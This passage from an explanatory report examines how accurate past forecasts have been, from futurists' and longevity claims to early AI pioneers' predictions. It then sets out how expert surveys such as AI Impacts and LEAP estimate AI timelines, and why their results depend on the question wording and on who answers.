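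Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, whose records were much worse. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy score of 3%, based on the part of Kaku's 1997 book he read, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. He found no correct predictions among those he could judge from Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller or Gerard O'Neill. O'Neill had expected many space colonies by about 2010. Most of Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to score.

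Luu thinks the science-fiction writers look better partly because of lenient grading. Arb sorted predictions into right, wrong, and ambiguous or near misses, and Karnofsky dropped the last group when he calculated the percentages. Luu would drop the ambiguous ones but count near misses as wrong. If a writer had 40 hits, 40 misses and 20 near misses, dropping the near misses would give an accuracy of 50%, and counting them as wrong would give 40%.

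Luu also objects to some of the hits. Arb marked a prediction that something "may well" happen as unambiguously right, although the prediction would have been true whether or not the thing happened. It gave the same mark to a passage that contained only questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Another hit was a prediction that the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent, which mostly described a trend already under way.

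These objections are convincing and make Arb's percentages look too high. But Luu accepts that even after he corrects for near misses, the three writers score well above the futurists on his own list. The two sets of results can't be used to work out a general success rate for futurists, because the people, predictions and grading all differed. Neither study compared its subjects with what well-informed people expected at the time, and Karnofsky acknowledges that he had no clear benchmark for "fine".

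Luu found some people with better records. The software engineer Steve Yegge got 4.5 out of nine on predictions he made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years of computing. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against people who had made wild claims. Luu also admired internal memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft executives predicted that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. He thinks Yegge and the executives did well because they understood their subject in depth and studied their mistakes, whereas the futurists applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely knew. This resembles Tetlock's description of hedgehogs. However, Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory because he knew they had done well, so he can't rule out that equally knowledgeable people did badly.

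Luu and Karnofsky's disagreement matters most for Karnofsky's last step, from casual guesses to careful AI forecasts. Luu doesn't think stating probabilities or writing long reports helps much if an important number is still a guess. He points to a model of transformative AI that Karnofsky relied on, in which the probability ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025. He thinks the forecasters estimated that fall in cost without deep knowledge of semiconductors. If he is right, readers should check where a forecast's most important numbers came from before trusting it more because of the work behind it.

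### Feasibility, timing and use

Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* is that futurists have been far better than educated opinion at judging what would become technically possible, as long as they didn't contradict known physics. But they were often too optimistic about timing, and showed little ability to predict social consequences or which inventions would sell.

Muehlhauser's view that futurists judge feasibility well is an impression from reading old predictions and histories of technology, and he says a systematic survey would be valuable. His method also has a problem with technologies that nobody has yet shown to be possible or impossible, because it counts whether informed opinion has moved towards the futurists. He counted AGI in their favour because more intellectuals took it seriously than in 1955. So part of his evidence is that other people came to agree with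 the futurists.

Dixon's forecast about telephones shows how someone can get a trend right and its effects wrong. He correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread, but didn't see that they would remove the need for extra lines. Kurzweil's prediction that most meetings and most teaching would be remote by 2019 failed for a different reason. The technology was available by then, but most people didn't use it that way until the pandemic forced them to in 2020.

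### Predictions about human enhancement

Predictions about changing the human body have mostly been less accurate than predictions about computers. An early example is a 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which used the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers. The 82 respondents made predictions on subjects from automation to space travel.

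The RAND panel predicted repairs to the body reasonably well. It expected artificial organs in the early 1980s, and surgeons implanted the Jarvik-7 artificial heart in 1982. It was too optimistic about enhancing healthy people. Its median forecast for drugs that produce a lasting increase in intelligence was around 2012, and no such drug exists in 2026. The panel also expected people to extend their intelligence by connecting their brains to computers early in this century. Some paralysed patients can now control a computer through a brain implant, but this restores a lost ability and doesn't make them more intelligent. The panel's forecast that chemical control of ageing would add 50 years to human life isn't due until about 2050.

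Kurzweil was far more optimistic about ageing. In 1999 he predicted a life expectancy of over 100 by 2019. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year annually within a decade. Life expectancy would then rise faster than people aged, a point that advocates call longevity escape velocity. According to Luu, life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and by only 0.1 among longer-lived Americans. The worldwide figure was high largely because poorer countries were catching up by preventing early deaths, so it is weak evidence of how long people can live once they've avoided those deaths.

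Between 2001 and 2016, Kurzweil moved his predicted date for longevity escape velocity back 18 years, from 2011 to 2029. Life expectancy at birth in the United States was about 77 in 2001 and is about 79 now.

He argued that the acceleration would come because medicine had become an information technology once scientists could read the genome. The cost of sequencing DNA did fall exponentially, but cheaper sequencing doesn't by itself make people live longer. Researchers still have to find treatments and test them for years to show that they work, and progress in those steps hasn't followed the same curve.

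Aubrey de Grey, a British biogerontologist, has made even larger claims. In 2004 he said that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. That person would now be about 82 and wouldn't turn 1,000 until around 2944, so nobody can confirm the prediction before then. His 2021 forecast is more useful because it includes both a date and a probability. He gave a 50% chance of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036.

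Two other researchers have bet on a more modest claim. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky disagreed, and they each invested $150, which they later doubled, for the winner's heirs to collect in 2150. Nobody has yet lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122. In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues reported that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the longest-lived populations, which supports his side for now. But Austad was betting on new treatments for ageing, and we can't predict from past mortality data whether someone will invent them.

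| Claim | Made | Due | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND panel: drugs that raise intelligence | 1964 | About 2012 | Not achieved |
| RAND panel: control of ageing adds 50 years | 1964 | About 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil: life expectancy over 100 | 1999 | 2019 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: computers built mainly from nanotubes | 1999 | 2019 | Wrong |
| Austad: a person reaches 150 | 2000 | 2150 | Open; the record is 122 |
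| Kurzweil: longevity escape velocity | 2001 | 2011 | Wrong; he moved it to 2029 |
| De Grey: 50% chance of escape velocity | 2021 | 2036 | Open |

Molecular nanotechnology has a similar history of missed dates. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described tiny machines that could build almost anything by placing molecules precisely. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be the main material for computing by 2019, and he forecast flying cars based on nanotechnology in 2026. Computer chips still use silicon, and nobody has built Drexler's general-purpose assembler. Chipmakers do work at the nanometre scale, but their methods are very different from those Drexler had in mind.

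In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists about brain preservation and emulation. The median respondent gave roughly a 40% chance that a suitably preserved brain would keep enough information to recover some long-term memories. The respondents' median dates for a working emulation were about 2045 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Kurzweil, by contrast, had suggested in 2005 that people would be able to upload their minds by the end of the 2030s.

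The worm seems to justify the neuroscientists' caution. Researchers published a map of the connections between its 302 neurons in 1986, and 40 years later nobody has an emulation that reproduces its full behaviour. A wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes as the animal learns. But neuroscientists have no track record of predicting emulations either, and a forecast for 2125 depends on a century of progress in computing and AI, which are outside their field. Their answer about preserved brains deserves more weight than their date because it is closer to what they study.

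## How good were the early predictions of human-level AI?

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is still three years away, but the field's founders gave dates that passed long ago. Most were far too early, and critics of AI forecasts still cite them. Later writers have made some of these predictions sound bolder than they were, so this section starts with the original wording.

### What the founders said

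In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, now known as the Turing test. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no "more than 70 percent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes, which means that machines would fool people at least 30% of the time by about 2000. GPT-4.5 did much better than that in 2025, so Turing was right about what computers would be able to do but as much as 25 years too early. Armstrong and colleagues report his 30% figure, but their summary, that an AI will pass the test by 2000, sounds much stronger.

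Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, said in a 1957 talk that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and he expected them to handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously. His best-known prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the early forecasts, dates it to 1960, while many other writers cite it from a 1965 book.

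Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes this prediction almost impossible to refute. In 1967 he was more definite, and wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "explosion" in which machines would design better machines. In 1959 he guessed that if a really useful artificial brain came within a century at all, it would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his estimate was 1978, and by 1970 it was about 1994, give or take ten years.

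| Prediction | Date it implies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: machines fool people 30% of the time | About 2000 | Achieved by 2025 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong |
| Good, 1962: machines cause an explosion in science | 1978 | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | 1990s | Wrong |
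| Good, 1970: a machine far surpasses the cleverest person | 1984–2004 | Wrong |

### How much hype was there?

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and tracked down many of the original predictions. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but later writers commonly exaggerate it. Simon's "any work" sentence, for example, comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. Simon expected them to continue driving earth-moving equipment and doing face-to-face work, because their comparative advantage would be greatest there.

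This context softens Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one. People can have a comparative advantage at a job that machines could do, because the machines may be more valuable doing other work. But Simon still seems to have thought that machines would be technically able to do everything by 1980.

A quotation that appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970 is much more likely to have been exaggerated. The journalist Brad Darrach reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article was unreliable in other ways. It gave Turing's first name as "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon for months at a time.

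Minsky later said that his real view at the time had matched a remark by his colleague John McCarthy, that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years. But Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, by which time the early optimism had already failed.

Others were sceptical. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, told the audience that he was no expert on computers. When McCarthy and Minsky later tried to persuade him that computers would soon do much more, he replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, largely agreed with Pierce. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

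Most early papers on AI gave no date, so it is hard to know what the typical researcher thought. The best evidence is a survey that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, covering 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Respondents estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years.

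Respondents answered in 1972, so the first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The second group's deadline passed in 2022, when few people would have said that such a system existed. The third group may still be right. If the second group's answers were spread evenly, the median would be about 2014, which was too early but much closer than Simon's 1980 or Good's 1978. The survey had a slight advantage in this comparison, because by 1972 its respondents had seen some of the early hopes fail.

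The next two decades also don't fit the popular story that AI researchers have always promised human-level AI soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. The collection of forecasts Muehlhauser used contains only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computing power. Senior researchers popularised the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn younger colleagues against overpromising.

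Muehlhauser guesses that he might have been swept up in the early hype if he had spent under 15 hours on the subject and mostly talked to optimists. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce. He can't really know this, since he made these guesses already knowing how things turned out. Karnofsky notes in *AI Timelines* that this study, unlike most of the others he relied on, had no outside review.

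### The Dartmouth organisers and Hubert Dreyfus

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues compared two early predictions to see whether people at the time could have told which was more reliable. One was the proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name, written in 1955 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The other was *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 attack on the field by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

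The Dartmouth proposal came from McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in two months.

It would have been hard to find forecasters better qualified than the organisers, who had learned a lot about what computers could do by building machines and developing theories. They had divided the problem into parts and understood some of the difficulties, such as the inefficiency of searching through every possibility. Armstrong and colleagues suspect that the organisers were confident because they had often solved complicated problems by making a simple model and improving it until it worked, and intelligence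 looked like another problem of this kind.

The optimism of the 1955 Dartmouth proposal was not unreasonable at the time. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so nobody had much reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. But there were some warning signs. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues judged the proposal "very wrong" but thought it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available in 1955.

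That verdict is a little harsh given the wording, in which the organisers promised an advance and set no date for human-level AI. But they do seem to have expected more than they got. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his hopes because AI was harder than they had thought.

Dreyfus had no background in computing. He argued that AI research went through a cycle in which early successes led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too, citing the ambiguity of language, the importance of context and the unconscious processes people use to recognise things. Armstrong and colleagues considered these points remarkably prescient, but thought he took them too far by claiming that computers might be near their limit and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines.

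Dreyfus, an outsider, was mostly right when leading experts were wrong. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that outsiders' predictions usually fail, and Dreyfus is famous partly because his didn't. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published an attack on AI in 1961. He argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled out machine intelligence, but he never explained why it didn't rule out human intelligence as well. Some experts also did better than others. Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, had serious doubts within six years.

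### How the verdicts look in 2026

Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had completed any of the Dartmouth tasks. As of 2026, that is no longer true of using language, and it is doubtful for the other tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that by February 2026 the best systems scored roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. They are unsure how much real abstraction this reflects. They also report that AI systems had begun to help with AI research, which is at least a step towards machines that improve themselves.

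The Dartmouth organisers' predictions about what was possible therefore look better now than they did in 2014, but their predictions about how long it would take do not. They were also wrong about the method. They hoped to describe each feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but engineers produced fluent language by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without first having to write down how language works.

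Dreyfus's record, by contrast, looks worse now than it did in 2014. He is still right about the delays, but his claims about limits already looked weak in 2014 because digital computers could win at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Language models now also routinely deal with ambiguity and context, which he thought computers couldn't handle.

How much weaker Dreyfus's prediction was depends on what he meant. Armstrong and colleagues read literally his claim that intelligent machines would need "non-digital automata", and language models count against that claim because they run on digital chips. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer that followed the hand-written symbolic rules of the 1960s. On that reading he was largely right, because researchers made their biggest gains after they moved away from such rules. Shannon came closer to describing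 what would replace them. In 1961 he suggested that machines for translation and pattern recognition might need a design in which no single component had a simple job and groups of components worked together. Neural networks are much like this, although they run as software on ordinary computers.

People who say that something can't be done look right until somebody does it. After that, even someone who wrongly predicted it would happen by 1980 may seem to have understood something that the sceptics missed. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes changing his mind in this way. He once thought that people who staked their careers on AI were making a bad bet, and he now says the bet succeeded more than he could have imagined. Their success shows that AI became important, but it doesn't show whether they got the dates right.

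### The dataset and the misread column

A few famous cases can't show how well experts predict in general, so researchers turned to a larger collection of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by searching the literature from 1950 to 2012. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 predictions. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the author gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Armstrong and Sotala reported that the 62 expert predictions looked almost the same as the 33 non-expert ones. About a third of each group (21 and 13 predictions) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did many of the 15 predictions that had already failed. They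 concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting dates.

But the dataset didn't record who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed this while using the same spreadsheet at AI Impacts. The spreadsheet had eight columns for how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts and non-experts. Sotala thought someone must have misread the column, and both he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

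The expert label seems to have covered experts who gave only their intuition as a reason, and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An AI researcher who used a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, was in the non-expert group, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts. Kurzweil, Good and three others were in both groups because they had made several predictions and explained only some of them. Given this overlap, it isn't surprising that the two groups gave similar answers.

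Grace found only about ten clearly misplaced entries, though about 30 more were doubtful for other reasons. The labels were therefore related to expertise, but too weakly to support the original conclusion.

Armstrong then repeated the analysis using four groups that AI Impacts had defined by research area. AGI researchers are those who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Group size that fits the percentages |
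|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 58 |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He didn't publish the group sizes, but those in the last column would reproduce every percentage. If they are right, the 13% for "others" is one prediction out of eight, and a second similar prediction among the eight would have doubled it.

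AGI researchers and futurists seem to have expected human-level AI soonest, and people outside these fields latest. But this doesn't show that any group was more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala's original finding that experts and non-experts gave similar dates couldn't have shown that experts were inaccurate either, since both groups could have been right.

In 2026, ten years after Grace's post corrected the mistaken finding, Sarma and colleagues repeated it in a report for the research organisation RAND, writing that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts. Language models drafted most of the report, and people checked the facts.

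### Is AI always 15 to 25 years away?

Part of this pattern remains after the correction. Armstrong still found that every group except "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but this range is wider than the original one, so it would include more predictions anyway. Among AI researchers outside the AGI group, 27% chose this range and 23% said more than 75 years, so there was little consensus on "about 20 years". AI Impacts found only weak evidence of a preference for dates around 20 years ahead, and little sign that bias explained it.

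AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, which has 65 predictions after removing duplicates and some unsuitable entries and adding a few new ones. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI similarly far in the future. That could mean that forecasters weren't learning much from new evidence, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they had little time to change. But all six predictions made before 1980 put AI sooner than the overall median of 30 years away. The chance of that would be 1.6% if each were equally likely to fall on either side of the median.

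The pattern can be clearer in one person's record. Good's central guesses were 20 years away in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970. In just over a decade, his expected date moved about 15 years later.

The data don't support a related theory, the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a person's age and how far away they thought AI was.

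### Who publishes a prediction

All these patterns come from predictions that people volunteered or agreed to give in an interview, and that someone later found. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a series of interviews by the transhumanist Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a site that MIRI had created, and a co-founder of MIRI belonged to the futurist circle. Researchers who searched on MIRI's behalf may have collected the predictions that were easiest for them to find.

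People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it, especially on AGI, and people who predict a surprising date have more reason to publish it. A researcher who thinks AI is a century away may well never mention it in print. Michie's survey is slight evidence that researchers with later dates were underrepresented in print. Simon, Minsky and Good had all published predictions of human-level AI within about a generation, yet 42% of the researchers Michie asked thought it would take more than 50 years.

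AI Impacts tested the idea by comparing later surveys with public statements from similar groups. About half the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. AI Impacts put the typical difference at around a decade, though the groups were small and didn't match closely. It also estimated that drawing predictions from an optimistic population, such as AGI researchers, could shift the median by around two decades.

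Correcting every public prediction by adding those years would be risky, because the estimates measure how far one group's dates differ from another's, and the more optimistic group may turn out to be closer to the truth. For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. As of 2026, both dates could still be wrong, but 2033 no longer looks obviously biased.

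## What do surveys of AI experts say, and how far do the answers depend on the question?

Survey organisers choose whom to ask, so they can reach researchers who would never publish a prediction. AI Impacts, the project behind the cleaned version of the MIRI dataset, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

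### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts invites every researcher it can contact who recently published at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. The first two rounds covered only two of the conferences. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about AI won't be especially likely to accept. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and AI Impacts pays respondents $50. In 2023 it invited around 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied.

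Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of some milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the "fixed-probability" version). The other half estimate how likely the milestone is within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-year" version). Both versions are about the same belief, but the fixed-year version consistently produces later dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that in 2023 the 50% date for machines doing every task was 17 years away in the fixed-probability version and 34 years away in the fixed-year version. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The 17-year difference is larger than the change between any two consecutive rounds of the survey.

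AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve gives that person's probability for every year, including years the survey didn't ask about. To combine the curves, AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the milestone has been reached by year t, and n is the number of people. The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%, which is different from the median of everyone's personal 50% dates. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, although neither person thinks the chance is 50%.

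A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always match three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer exactly, and the combined results hardly changed.

### From 2061 to 2042

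The survey's main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider when HLMI will be feasible, not when people will adopt it. It also asks them to assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work.

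| Round | Respondents | 50% date for every task (HLMI) | Years away | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059, later revised to 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The HLMI date barely moved in the six years to 2022, then shifted 13 years earlier in about 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. By December 2024 it had shifted another five years earlier, to 2042. That date is newly published, but the respondents answered before seeing any of the models released in 2025 and 2026.

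*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the older survey that Karnofsky considered most useful, reported a median date of around 2040–2050 for a 50% chance of HLMI. It defined HLMI as able to do most professions at a typical person's level. We would expect an earlier date under this definition than under a stricter one, even from people with identical views about AI, so the survey's date doesn't establish that researchers have returned to a view they held before 2016.

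### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts calls the second milestone "full automation of labor". It occurs when, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions about jury service and feasibility are the same as for the first milestone.

In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, a gap of 69 years. Yet the two milestones seem nearly equivalent, and full automation of labour shouldn't come later. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labour could even come first, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

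The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curve-fitting didn't produce it. The table gives the median answer to each question in 2023, from Adamczewski's reanalysis.

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
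| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising and don't know what causes it. They suggest several possible explanations:

- Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who expect a disruption would give later dates for occupations.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also name a job they expect to be among the last that machines can do. Thinking about difficult cases may make full automation seem further away.
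- People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- They may answer when employers will actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The disruption explanation seems too weak to account for most of the gap, since respondents would have to expect something to delay AI by decades. The jobs people named give some support to the second explanation. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical work, then science, then healthcare. These are jobs they do or know something about, and it is easier to think of obstacles to automating a job when you know its details. AI Impacts could test this by asking about the same occupations before the question about tasks.

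People who quote only one of the dates are choosing between very different forecasts. Adamczewski found that reports of the survey mention the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. He combined the answers to both questions and got a 50% date of 2073. Combining them makes sense if both questions measure one underlying belief and the wording pushes the answers in different directions. But if many respondents misread the question about occupations, the combined date includes their mistake. Until we know which is true, quoting both dates is more informative.

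### What the 50% date hides

The respondents disagree so much that a single date can't represent their views well. When asked in 2023 when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, about 15% answered seven years or less, another 15% answered 50 years or more, and the remaining 70% gave answers between 2030 and 2073. Many didn't realise how much their colleagues disagreed with them. When AI Impacts asked how far their view of HLMI's timing differed from that of a typical AI researcher, 44% answered "not much".

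Opinions about occupations were even more divided. For both 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group that thought full automation by that year almost certain and another that thought it almost impossible. An average of 50% here mainly reflects the sizes of the two groups.

This also makes the choice between mean and median important. Suppose five people give a milestone chances of 5%, 5%, 10%, 90% and 90% by some year. The mean is 40% and the median is 10%. The published method uses the mean, which lets a confident minority pull the early part of the curve up and a sceptical minority hold the later part down. By that method, the chance of full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski's combined forecast uses the median and reaches 80% by 2103, but he rates his confidence in switching to the median as "very low".

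Averaging the years would be much worse than either. The mean time until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

Adamczewski recommends giving two dates, each with its probability, instead of a single date. In his summary, the median expert gives a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations can be automated by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also gives the range of opinion for each date. For 2048, a quarter of the experts put the chance below 1% and a quarter put it above 60%.

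### Who answers the surveys

The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024, when AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations. These rates are normal for a survey of this size, and another recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%. But the people who don't reply make up most of the field, so their views could change the average a great deal. In 2023 the respondents gave an average chance of 50% for HLMI by 2047. If the other 85% would have given 40%, the average for everyone invited would have been 41.5%. Having thousands of respondents doesn't correct this, because a large sample reduces random error but not bias.

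One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had been less likely to open the survey. Grace thinks any such effect is small. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few left when they saw questions about human extinction. Respondents who had barely thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median risk of extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that the 5% figure doesn't come from an excess of worried researchers. It is weaker evidence that the forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are unbiased, since someone can expect it soon without worrying about it.

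The known biases don't all shift the dates in the same direction. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and were less likely to respond, so a more representative sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. The survey also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. In the other direction, Sarma and colleagues share Karnofsky's concern that surveys may overrepresent optimists.

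The missing company researchers are a particular concern because they seem to have different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. This could be because company researchers see unreleased models, or because people who expect rapid progress choose to work at these companies. Only the first explanation would justify giving company researchers' opinions extra weight.

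### LEAP's experts and superforecasters

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveys the same people every month. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the panel's experts. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public, whose answers can be compared with the experts' on the same questions.

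In its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation in every sector. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation.
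- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members will agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year, assuming this happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

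The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so it doesn't mean a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's view, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it would reach 50% in about 2057 or 2058.

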